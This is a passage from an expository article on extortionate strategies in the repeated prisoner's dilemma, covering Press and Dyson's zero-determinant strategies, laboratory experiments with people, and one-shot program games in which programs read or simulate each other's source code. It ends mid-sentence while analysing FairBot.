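# Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and among programs that read each other's code

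## Repeated games, and one-shot games between programs that read each other

Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma means committing to a rule that makes full cooperation the opponent's best reply but still leaves the extorter with the larger gain. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced such rules for the repeated game, in which the same two players meet many times. A separate line of work concerns players who meet only once but act through computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code before moving. Both settings allow stable cooperation where the plain one-shot game does not, because a player can make her moves depend on the opponent's earlier moves in the repeated game, and on the opponent's code in the game between programs. This similarity raises the question of whether extortion is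 also possible in a single encounter between programs.

### The donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom the police invite to testify against each other. An easy version to calculate with is the donation game, which Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, describe as follows: a player who cooperates pays a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, with *b* larger than *c*, and a player who defects does nothing. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the payoffs are these (yours first, the other player's second):

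| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperating lowers your own payoff by 1 in both cases, so defection strictly dominates it, meaning that defection is better whatever the other player does. The same holds for the other player, so you both defect and get 0 each, although you could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only her own.

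One formula covers nearly all the arithmetic needed to analyze extortion. If you cooperate with probability *p* and the other player with probability *q*, your expected payoff is 3*q* − *p* and the other player's is 3*p* − *q*. Cooperating therefore lowers your own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The formula also gives the average payoffs per round over a long series of games if *p* and *q* are the fractions of rounds in which each player cooperates, so we can use it to compare repeated play with a single encounter.

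### Repeated play and tit for tat

In the repeated game, the two players face the same choice each round, and each player's score is her average payoff per round. Theorists usually assume infinitely many rounds, because a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in any round. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so defecting in the second-to-last round can't lose her any cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

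A strategy for the repeated game can use the whole history of play, but a *memory-one* strategy uses only the latest round. Four numbers describe it: the probability of cooperating after both players cooperated, after you cooperated and the opponent defected, after you defected and the opponent cooperated, and after both defected. In that order, (1, 1, 1, 1) is unconditional cooperation and (0, 0, 0, 0) is unconditional defection. The restriction is milder than it looks, because Press and Dyson proved that an opponent with a longer memory gains nothing from it against a memory-one player. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, some memory-one strategy would have produced the same scores.

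Tit for tat is the memory-one strategy (1, 0, 1, 0). It repeats the opponent's previous move, usually after opening with cooperation, so the numbers of times the two players have cooperated never differ by more than one. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction *q* of the rounds, then in the long run so does the tit-for-tat player, and the formula gives each of them 3*q* − *q* = 2*q*. The opponent can change how much they both get, but in the long run he can't get more than the tit-for-tat player.

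He therefore does best by always cooperating, which earns him an average of 2 per round. If he defects once, he gets 3 in that round, but she defects in the next. If he then cooperates to restore cooperation, he gets −1, so his total for the two rounds is 2, compared with 4 if both had cooperated throughout.

Tit for tat became famous by winning the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Later work has weakened its reputation as a way to win tournaments. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performs well in all kinds of them. Tit for tat also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Press and Dyson point out that the score of two tit-for-tat players is indeterminate. In the donation game, the players each average 2 if both open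 with cooperation, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Tit for tat matters for extortion because it lets one player fix the relation between the two scores without the other's consent. It makes the scores equal, and Press and Dyson found memory-one strategies that impose an unequal ratio.

### The program game

None of this is possible in a single round between people, since there is no earlier move to respond to. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, got around this with an observation that goes back to John von Neumann's early work on computers. A program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read.

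In a program game, each player submits a program without knowing what the other will submit. A computer then runs both programs, giving each the other's source code as input. Each program outputs a move or a probability of cooperating, and the two outputs determine the players' payoffs in the donation game. The game is played once. The moves count as simultaneous, so neither program receives the other's move, and each can base its choice only on the other's code.

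Two technical points need settling before the game is well defined. A program may run for ever, so Tennenholtz admits only programs that are certain to stop, while Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also allows the rules to treat endless running as some default move such as defection. Many programs also need their own source code, for instance to compare it with the opponent's. Oesterheld simply assumes that they have it, and notes that nothing depends on this, since a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text. (His payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma are 3, 4, 0 and 1, which is the donation game above with 1 added to every number. The addition changes no player's preferences.)

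Others considered such games before Tennenholtz. Oesterheld traces the idea to papers by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 and to a book by Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named the field open-source game theory. They apply it to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses "open-source game" and "program game" for the same thing.

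A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Write A(B) for the move that program A outputs when its input is program B, and *u* for the first player's payoff. The pair (A, B) is a program equilibrium if, for every other program A′ that the first player might have submitted,

*u*(A(B), B(A)) ≥ *u*(A′(B), B(A′)),

and if the same holds with the players exchanged. The important term is the last one. When the first player replaces A with A′, the second player's program stays the same, but its *move* may change from B(A) to B(A′), because B now has different code as its input. The argument for defection in the plain game compared your two moves while holding the other player's move fixed. Between programs that comparison is no longer available, and so defection no longer dominates.

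### A program that cooperates only with its copies

Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.

If one player submits any other program, the two texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The deviating program then earns 0 by defecting, −1 by cooperating, or something in between if it randomises, all less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. This holds whatever the deviating program does, because any change in the text is enough to lose the other side's cooperation. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, and the players cooperate even though the game is played only once.

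Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that any pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs that make those moves unconditionally. Access to source code thus adds mutual cooperation as an equilibrium outcome without removing mutual defection. It also adds other outcomes, including some with unequal payoffs.

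CliqueBot's weakness is that it relies on an exact match between programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls such equilibria "extremely fragile", because if two people write slightly different versions of the program, the versions defect on each other. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives Filan the example of one programmer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs are not identical, so both defect and each programmer gets 0.

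The search for sturdier programs has produced two alternatives to comparing text, so that a program can use the opponent's code in three ways.

- **Comparison.** The program checks the opponent's text against a pattern, such as its own source, which is quick but makes the result depend on spelling.
- **Simulation.** The program runs the opponent's code to find out what it does, which works even on code that nobody can interpret but can go on for ever if the opponent's program runs a simulation in return.
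- **Proof.** The program searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent's program will behave in a certain way, which gives certainty when the search succeeds but may be hopeless for something as opaque as a large neural network.

### What counts as extortion

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, extortion refers to the incentives a strategy creates, not to a spoken threat. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, list three properties of an extortionate strategy. It enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. It cooperates often enough that the opponent's best response is to cooperate fully. It is also designed to cooperate less often than the opponent, so that the extortioner earns more.

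Extortion does not require the linear relation found in Press and Dyson's strategies. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, looked for extortion in a different game, where group members paid into a common account and were likely to lose their remaining money if the total fell short of a target. The extortioners consistently paid in less than the others from game to game and so earned more, while the others did best by making up the shortfall. In both cases, the extortioner makes a fixed commitment under which the opponent does best by cooperating fully but still gains less than the extortioner.

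Suppose a player in the donation game can guarantee that she will cooperate 0.6 times as often as her opponent. If he cooperates at rate *q*, he earns 3 × 0.6*q* − *q* = 0.8*q*, and she earns 3*q* − 0.6*q* = 2.4*q*. He earns most by cooperating every time, which gives him 0.8 and her 2.4. The *extortion factor*, written χ (the Greek letter chi), is her gain over mutual defection divided by his. Mutual defection gives both players 0 in this game, so the factor here is 2.4 / 0.8 = 3. A player who matches her opponent's cooperation in full, as tit for tat does, has a factor of 1.

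If she returns a fraction *f* of his cooperation, he earns (3*f* − 1)*q*, so she must return more than a third for him to gain by cooperating. At exactly one third he is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and below that he loses by cooperating.

Plain exploitation leaves the victim below that floor. A player who always defects against someone who always cooperates earns 3 and leaves him with −1, a much more lopsided result than extortion can give. But this victim is making a mistake. He could raise his payoff to 0 by defecting, and presumably will once he understands his situation. A victim of extortion can understand his situation perfectly and still have no better move, because cooperating less lowers his own payoff along with the extortioner's. Extortion therefore doesn't depend on a naive opponent, as exploitation does, and works on anyone who maximises his own payoff and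 takes the extortioner's commitment as given.

That last condition matters because an opponent who believes that the extortioner might relent has a reason to hold out. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Their extortioner is safe from this only if she has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch". In a program game the rules fix her strategy, since nobody can alter a program after submitting it.

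### From past moves to source code

A submitted program is thus a natural way to attempt extortion, but it is not obvious that one can hold the two players' expected payoffs to an unequal ratio whatever program the opponent submits. An extortionate strategy in the repeated game controls the players' average payoffs over many rounds by responding to each round in the next. A one-shot program makes a single move and has no earlier rounds to respond to.

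Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski describe the extortionate strategies of the repeated game as "rather inconspicuous", because no single selfish move gives them away and the bias emerges only over many rounds. When programs can read each other's source code, the bias is visible before either one moves. This might make an extortionate demand more effective, since the opponent doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. It might also make the demand easier to refuse, because the opponent can submit a program that looks for such demands and defects whenever it finds one.

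When two extortioners meet in repeated play, they hold each other to a gain of zero, as Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund note. If each insists on three times the other's gain, each player's gain must be nine times itself, which is true only of zero. Extortioners that can read code have an option that the repeated game does not offer. They can check for their own copies, as CliqueBot does, and treat them differently from everyone else. Do they still do badly against each other?

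## Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy for the repeated game

In the repeated donation game, suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.6 if her opponent cooperated in the last round, and defects if he defected. She then returns 60% of his cooperation, which enforces an extortion factor of 3. Press and Dyson discovered a large family of memory-one strategies, including this one, that each enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does.

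The donation game makes this easy to see, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. In most prisoner's dilemmas, these amounts depend on what the other player does. In Press and Dyson's examples, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other player defects, so counting how often each player cooperates is not enough to prove the general result. There are two proofs that cover the general case.

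### The averaging proof

The shorter proof follows the extortioner's own behaviour from round to round. Akin (2013) gives this proof in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* and credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, who took the idea from a 1997 article by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund.

She cooperates with probability *p*₁ after mutual cooperation, *p*₂ after she cooperated and he defected, *p*₃ after she defected and he cooperated, and *p*₄ after mutual defection. The fractions of rounds that end in these four outcomes are *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and *v*₄.

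The change in her probability of cooperating from one round to the next depends on what both players just did. If both cooperated, her probability goes from 1 to *p*₁, a change of *p*₁ − 1. If she cooperated and he defected, the change is *p*₂ − 1. If she defected, her probability starts at 0, so the change is *p*₃ if he cooperated and *p*₄ if he defected.

Add up these changes over *N* rounds. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves only her probability of cooperating at the end minus her probability at the start. That difference is at most 1 in size, so the average change per round is at most 1/*N*, and it shrinks to zero as the game goes on. In the long run, therefore,

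*v*₁(*p*₁ − 1) + *v*₂(*p*₂ − 1) + *v*₃*p*₃ + *v*₄*p*₄ = 0.

In other words, she switches from cooperation to defection exactly as often as she switches back. For the rule (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0), the equation rearranges to *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 0.6(*v*₁ + *v*₃). The left side is how often she cooperates and the bracket on the right is how often he does, so this is the 60% rule again.

The step from frequencies to payoffs depends on her choice of the four probabilities. Suppose she picks three constants α, β and γ. For each outcome, she makes the number that multiplies its frequency in the equation equal to α times her payoff in that outcome, plus β times his payoff, plus γ. The equation then becomes a statement about average payoffs. If *x* is her average score and *y* is his,

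α*x* + β*y* + γ = 0.

She has put the two scores on a line she chose. Her only constraint is that *p*₁ to *p*₄ are probabilities and must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out some lines.

### The determinant proof

Press and Dyson derived the same equation with a longer argument. They first assumed that both players have memory-one strategies, so that the outcome of each round fixes the chances of the four possible outcomes in the next. These chances form a 4 × 4 matrix *M*. The long-run fractions *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the ones that *M* leaves unchanged, so multiplying them by *M* − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, gives zero. By Cramer's rule, a standard result about linear equations, the long-run average of any four numbers, one for each outcome, is then proportional to the determinant of *M* − *I* with its last column replaced by those numbers.

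The first column of *M* holds the chances that both players cooperate next, and the second column holds the chances that she cooperates and he defects. Adding the first column to the second doesn't change the determinant, and each sum is the chance that she cooperates, which doesn't depend on his probabilities. With *I* subtracted, the second column is (*p*₁ − 1, *p*₂ − 1, *p*₃, *p*₄), the same four numbers as in the averaging proof.

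A determinant is zero if one of its columns is a multiple of another. If she matches her column to the combination of payoffs in the last column, the determinant is zero, and so is the long-run average of that combination. This is why Press and Dyson call these strategies *zero-determinant*. The mathematician Shulman noted in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) that the argument takes only undergraduate linear algebra, and was astonished that nobody had found it in decades of work on the game.

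The averaging proof is more general, since it assumes nothing about how he chooses his moves, but the determinant shows that both players have the same power. Adding the first column to the third produces a column that only he controls, so he can impose a line too. If both players do so, their scores settle where the two lines cross, which for two extortioners is the mutual-defection payoff.

### The extortion formula

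Press and Dyson show that a player can't fix her own score. The only strategy that formally satisfies the equations for doing so is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats her first move forever. But she can fix her opponent's score at any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In the donation game, if she always cooperates after he cooperates and does so with probability 2/3 after he defects, he gets exactly 2 per round, whatever he does. If he defects more, what he saves by not cooperating equals what he loses because she cooperates less. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described strategies of this kind in 1997, calling them equalizers.

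To extort, she ties the two scores together. Let *T* be the payoff of a lone defector, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *S* the payoff of a lone cooperator. She wants her gain over *P* to be χ times his, so that *x* − *P* = χ(*y* − *P*). The four probabilities that achieve this are

*p*₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(*R* − *P*)
*p*₂ = 1 − φ[(*P* − *S*) + χ(*T* − *P*)]
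*p*₃ = φ[(*T* − *P*) + χ(*P* − *S*)]
*p*₄ = 0.

(Press and Dyson divide each payoff difference by *P* − *S*, which is 1 in both games considered here.) The number φ (phi) is positive and small enough to keep *p*₂ from falling below zero. It sets how readily she changes her move, since halving φ halves her chance of switching after every outcome, but it doesn't affect the ratio of the gains.

The last probability, that of cooperating after mutual defection, has to be zero, so an extortioner never makes the first move back to cooperation. If she sometimes did, an opponent who always defects would get more than *P* while she got less, which would break the ratio.

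In the donation game, *R* − *P* is 2, *P* − *S* is 1 and *T* − *P* is 3. With χ = 3, the formula gives (1 − 4φ, 1 − 10φ, 6φ, 0), so φ can be at most 0.1. At that limit the strategy is (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0), the rule at the start of this section. At φ = 0.05 it is (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0). She now cooperates half the time after a round in which only he defected, but is slower to resume cooperating after a round in which only he cooperated. Overall, she still cooperates 0.6 times as often as he does, and if he always cooperates, she again scores 2.4 and he scores 0.8.

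In this game, a player with extortion factor χ cooperates (3 + χ)/(1 + 3χ) times as often as her opponent, by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's formula for donation games. The scores below are against an opponent who always cooperates.

| Extortion factor χ | Fraction of his cooperation she returns | Her score | His score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
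| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 0.26 |
| Limit as χ grows | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0 |

The extortioner gains less than her opponent loses. Moving from a fair split to an extortion factor of 3 raises her score by 0.4 per round and lowers his by 1.2. Raising the factor further adds at most another 0.27 to her score, while his incentive to cooperate shrinks toward zero. Press and Dyson make the same point about their own payoffs, where her best possible score approaches 13/3 as χ grows but his falls toward 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

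Their worked example, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, also uses χ = 3. The largest allowed φ is then 1/13, and they use half that, which gives the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). If he cooperates fully, she scores about 3.73 and he scores about 1.91. She gains 2.73 over mutual defection and he gains 0.91, a ratio of 3. She earns more than the 3 points of mutual cooperation, although she cooperates after most rounds of mutual cooperation.

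### Why a longer memory doesn't help

A victim cannot escape by using more of the history than the extortioner does, whether he defects every tenth round or changes his behaviour too fast for the averages to settle. The averaging proof assumes nothing about his strategy and uses only how often each outcome occurs and how she responds to it. If he defects every tenth round against the rule (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0), he cooperates 90% of the time and she cooperates 54% of the time. He earns 0.72 per round, less than the 0.8 he would get by cooperating throughout, and she earns 2.16.

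Press and Dyson's proof shows why his longer memory gives him no advantage over her. Her next move depends only on the last round and on chance, so once he knows the last round, older rounds don't help him predict what she will do. Averaging his behaviour over all the histories that end in the same last round gives a memory-one strategy that would have produced the same scores, so the game can be analysed as if both players remembered only the last round.

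Press and Dyson prove in the same way that the opponent gains nothing by changing his strategy quickly. Over a long game, his changing probabilities of cooperating have the same effect as if he had played their averages from the start.

### Games of finite length

These results assume that the game never ends. In a game of *N* rounds, the averaging proof still limits how far the scores can be from the line, because the average change in her cooperation is at most 1/*N*. For the rule (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0), her expected average score therefore differs from three times his by at most 10/*N*, which is about 0.17 after 60 rounds and 0.02 after 500. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski derive a similar estimate for their experiment and conclude that the strategies lose little of their power if there are enough rounds.

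Suppose instead that the length of the game is random: after each round it continues with probability *w*, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*). *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) shows that she can then enforce the ratio exactly, rather than approximately, in expected payoffs. To do so, she must defect in the first round and divide the probabilities from the formula by *w*.

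Both adjustments make sense in the donation game. If she opened with cooperation, an opponent who always defects would gain 3 and she would lose 1, and she could not restore the ratio in any later round. She divides by *w* because she answers his cooperation one round later, and that round takes place only with probability *w*. To return 60% of his cooperation on average, she must cooperate in that round with probability 0.6/*w* if it takes place. If *w* is 0.9, the rule becomes (2/3, 0, 2/3, 0).

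Since 0.6/*w* can't exceed 1, a factor of 3 requires *w* to be at least 0.6, which is an expected length of only two and a half rounds. At exactly 0.6, she defects first and then plays tit for tat. For a general factor χ, Ichinose and Masuda's condition for the donation game is that *w* must be at least (χ + 3)/(3χ + 1). Short games therefore rule out mild extortion. If *w* is 0.5, the smallest factor she can enforce is 5, and if it is 1/3 or less, she can't extort at all. The game too often ends before she can return his cooperation, so she can't enforce a gentler ratio. A longer memory doesn't help him, just as in the endless game.

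### An opponent who adapts and an opponent who bargains

The theorem fixes the ratio between the two gains, but the extorted player still decides how large they are. In the donation game with χ = 3, he can choose any outcome on the line from zero for both players to 0.8 for him and 2.4 for the extortioner. His choice depends on how he thinks about her, and Press and Dyson distinguish two cases.

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if he adjusts his strategy to raise his own score and ignores his opponent's score and strategy. He might be a person who learns by trial and error, or a program that makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its score. Against an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, cooperating raises his score, so he gradually cooperates more. Press and Dyson checked that this can begin even if he starts by always defecting. With their payoffs, his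 score rises as soon as he begins to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. The same is true in the donation game.

Press and Dyson had no proof that he would always reach full cooperation. In the runs they display, she plays with an extortion factor of 5, he adjusts his strategy in small steps, and ten different versions of his learning rule all end at the maximum, with about 3.94 for her and 1.59 for him. Mirani and McAvoy (2021) report in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* that Chen and Zinger later proved that every such path leads to the maximum if the payoffs satisfy certain restrictions. Mirani and McAvoy then found prisoner's dilemmas outside those restrictions in which a selfish learner can get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves, although a larger change would earn him more.

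The other kind of opponent has a theory of mind, meaning that he attributes a strategy to the extortioner and believes she may change it in response to what he does. Press and Dyson argue that for him the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game, in which he accepts her extortion factor by cooperating or rejects it by defecting.

Rejection hurts her three times as much as it hurts him. In each round of mutual defection in the donation game, he gets 0.8 less than he would by accepting, and she gets 2.4 less. If she gives in and they share the gains equally, he earns 2 per round, 1.2 more than under extortion. Seven rounds of fair play would then make up for what he lost in ten rounds of refusal.

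Protesting against extortion is worthwhile for the opponent only if the extortioner might give in. If she has "gone to lunch", she won't notice his protest, and he only loses by it. Press and Dyson therefore advise the extortioner to choose a factor, say 3, and then decide whether to stay. If her opponent merely adapts, she should leave the strategy running and go. If he has a theory of mind, she should watch for signs of refusal and may have to lower the factor, perhaps to 1.

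Press and Dyson suggest a truce for two players who both know about zero-determinant strategies: each fixes the *other's* score at the mutual-cooperation payoff. In the donation game, both could use the equalizer described above and earn 2 each. Neither can raise her own score by defecting, because the other player controls it.

Shulman questions whether describing this requires a theory of mind. A player who defects in the hope of a better offer, and cooperates once he gets it, is following a single strategy with a very long memory. This doesn't contradict the result about memory, which applies only while the extortioner's strategy stays fixed. Shulman also points out that tit for tat rejects her ultimatum without any reasoning about her. Tit for tat keeps the two players' rates of cooperation equal, while she keeps hers at 0.6 of his, and both conditions can be met only if neither player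 cooperates.

When only one player adapts, the other has the advantage, so a fixed strategy can also push an extortioner toward fairness. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) identifies a class of fixed strategies, called unbending, against which an extortioner who tries to raise her own score does best by becoming fair. These include zero-determinant strategies more generous than the extortioner's own. We can use the linear relations to construct one for the donation game. Her opponent always cooperates after she cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2/7 after she defects, which makes his shortfall from 2 twice as large as hers. If she plays fair, both earn 2. If she extorts with χ = 3, she earns 1.2 and he earns 0.4, and a larger factor lowers both scores further. He still earns less than she does, but she would profit by lowering her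 factor to 1.

### Two experiments with people

People learn from experience, but they also turn down unfair offers. Two laboratory studies of how people react to an extortioner who never changes her strategy reached opposite conclusions about whether extortion benefits her.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski ran their experiment in late 2013 with 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. In each round, a lone defector received €0.50, two cooperators received €0.30 each, two defectors received €0.10 each and a lone cooperator received nothing. These are Press and Dyson's payoffs at ten cents a point. Every student also received €10 for taking part.

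The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a machine, or how many rounds there would be. Participants learned only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds", according to a later analysis of the data, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022).

Two of the programs were extortionate. The stronger one defected in the first round and then played (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0), which is the extortion formula for χ = 3 with φ at its maximum of 1/13. The milder one used χ = 1.5. The other two programs used *generous* zero-determinant strategies, which cooperate in the first round and tie the players' scores to the payoff for mutual cooperation instead of the payoff for mutual defection. If the players score below the payoff for mutual cooperation, the generous player falls further below it than the opponent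 does.

A participant who wanted to earn as much money as possible should have cooperated in every round against any of them. The predictions below are for such a participant.

| Program | Its predicted earnings per round against full cooperation | Its actual earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.37 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | €0.33 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.30 | €0.235 |
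| Strong generosity | €0.30 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people who faced them. Students in the strong extortion group received €17.65 on average, made up of a €10 fee and about €0.13 per round. But the extortionate programs earned less than the generous ones, because people cooperated with them only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 30% to 40%, which was not statistically significant, and a third of the people facing them never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

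Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret this as costly punishment. A participant who cooperated ten percentage points less with the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program about 2.9 cents. They thought it unlikely that people had too little time to learn that cooperation paid, since the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also wrote in a questionnaire that equality had influenced their decisions.

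Their data suggest another possible reason. People cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected. An extortioner defects often, so someone who tends to copy the other player's last move will also defect often and may never discover what steady cooperation would earn. Unlike deliberate punishment, this habit requires no judgment about the extortioner's overall strategy.

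In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. They used the strong extortioner and the strong generous program from the earlier study, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points converted to cash. They varied two conditions that the German study had held fixed. Participants played either 60 or 500 rounds, after which the game ended with probability 0.1 in each further round. Half were told that they faced a fixed computer program, and the rest were told only that they faced a "fixed opponent". Each combination of length, information and program had 32 participants.

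The table shows which program earned more in each condition.

| | Told of a fixed computer program | Told of a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference | Generous |
| **500 rounds** | Extortionate | Generous |

Among informed participants who played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. People cooperated with the two programs about equally often, 68% and 65% of the time. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Over the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13 points, more than mutual cooperation would have given it but well short of the 3.73 it would have averaged if people had always cooperated.

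The two studies are consistent. When uninformed participants played 60 rounds, as in the German study, generosity again earned more than extortion. Lack of time alone can't explain why extortion failed, because uninformed participants who played 500 rounds cooperated less with the extortioner as the game went on. Information alone wasn't enough either, since informed participants who played only 60 rounds gave the extortioner no advantage. A probabilistic strategy takes a long time to recognize, and Wang and colleagues suggest that 60 rounds may be too few.

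The informed participants knew that the extortioner's strategy was fixed, or in Press and Dyson's terms, that it had gone to lunch. They had no reason to hold out for a better offer, and 500 rounds gave them time to adapt. The uninformed participants could still hope that punishing their opponent would make it more generous. But the words "fixed computer program" also told the informed participants that their opponent wasn't a person. Wang and colleagues point out that people may demand less fairness from a machine, and they leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way. Their experiment therefore supports the theory but doesn't show which of the two facts made people give in.

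### Later experiments

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), Becks and Milinski studied whether people become extortioners themselves. They had people play 49 rounds against each other, and in some groups players got a €10 bonus for earning more than their partner. Players who behaved like extortioners in those groups did earn more than their partners. But leaving the bonus aside, they earned less than generous players did in the groups without a bonus, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. Their partners often defected in protest, even though this lowered their own earnings, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

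Unequal power can make extortion profitable even without a prize. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) studied players who had more power than their partners, and compared those who used it to extort with those who did not. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1. The extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. Unlike the victims in the German study, these partners did not retaliate enough to make extortion a losing strategy.

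Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, applied the comparison with the ultimatum game to data from 50 people's repeated ultimatum offers, recasting them as a repeated two-move game. The people earned less than a computerised opponent that put most weight on its own share, and Pulcu concludes that they failed to escape extortion. This is a weak test of Press and Dyson's claim, because the computer accepted or rejected offers according to a fixed formula that nobody's play could have changed.

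The later experiment most relevant to programs that read each other's code varied what the victim could see. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a trust game, in which one player does best by cooperating if she expects her partner to cooperate often enough, while the partner is tempted to defect. The partner can extort her by cooperating just often enough to keep her trust. This is difficult if she sees only his last move, because a single defection looks the same whether he defects a quarter of the time or always, so she can't hold him to a promised rate of cooperation.

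Players chose their moves round by round and met a new partner each time. In one version of the experiment, the player deciding whether to trust her partner saw only his last move, and in the other she saw how often he had cooperated so far. When only the last move was visible, none of the 27 partners earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. When the rate was visible, 10 of 29 did. The researchers also ran both versions with strategies that participants submitted in advance as simple computer programs. Again no partner succeeded when only the last move was visible, but 17 of 29 did when the other player's program could respond to the exact probability that theirs would cooperate. About half of these 29 partners chose to cooperate 75% of the time.

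## A one-shot program that extorts by simulating its opponent

A program that plays only once can still respond to its opponent by running the opponent's code to see what move it makes. If the program cooperates with 60% probability when the simulated opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise, it should hold the two players' expected payoffs to the same ratio of 3 as the repeated-game strategy.

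### Programs that simulate each other and still stop

The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent and copies its move. If both players submit it, each program keeps running the other and neither ever produces a move.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by giving the program a small chance of moving without simulating anything. His ε-grounded FairBot works as follows:

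```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent on FairBot's source code
               and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, each call ends the chain with probability ε and otherwise starts another call. The chance that the chain is still going after *k* calls is (1 − ε)^*k*, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows, so the programs stop with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates unconditionally, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it called, so both players cooperate.

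The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 if ε is 0.1, so a smaller ε means a longer wait. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that this is wasteful and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the calls.

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* when he faces FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and he earns

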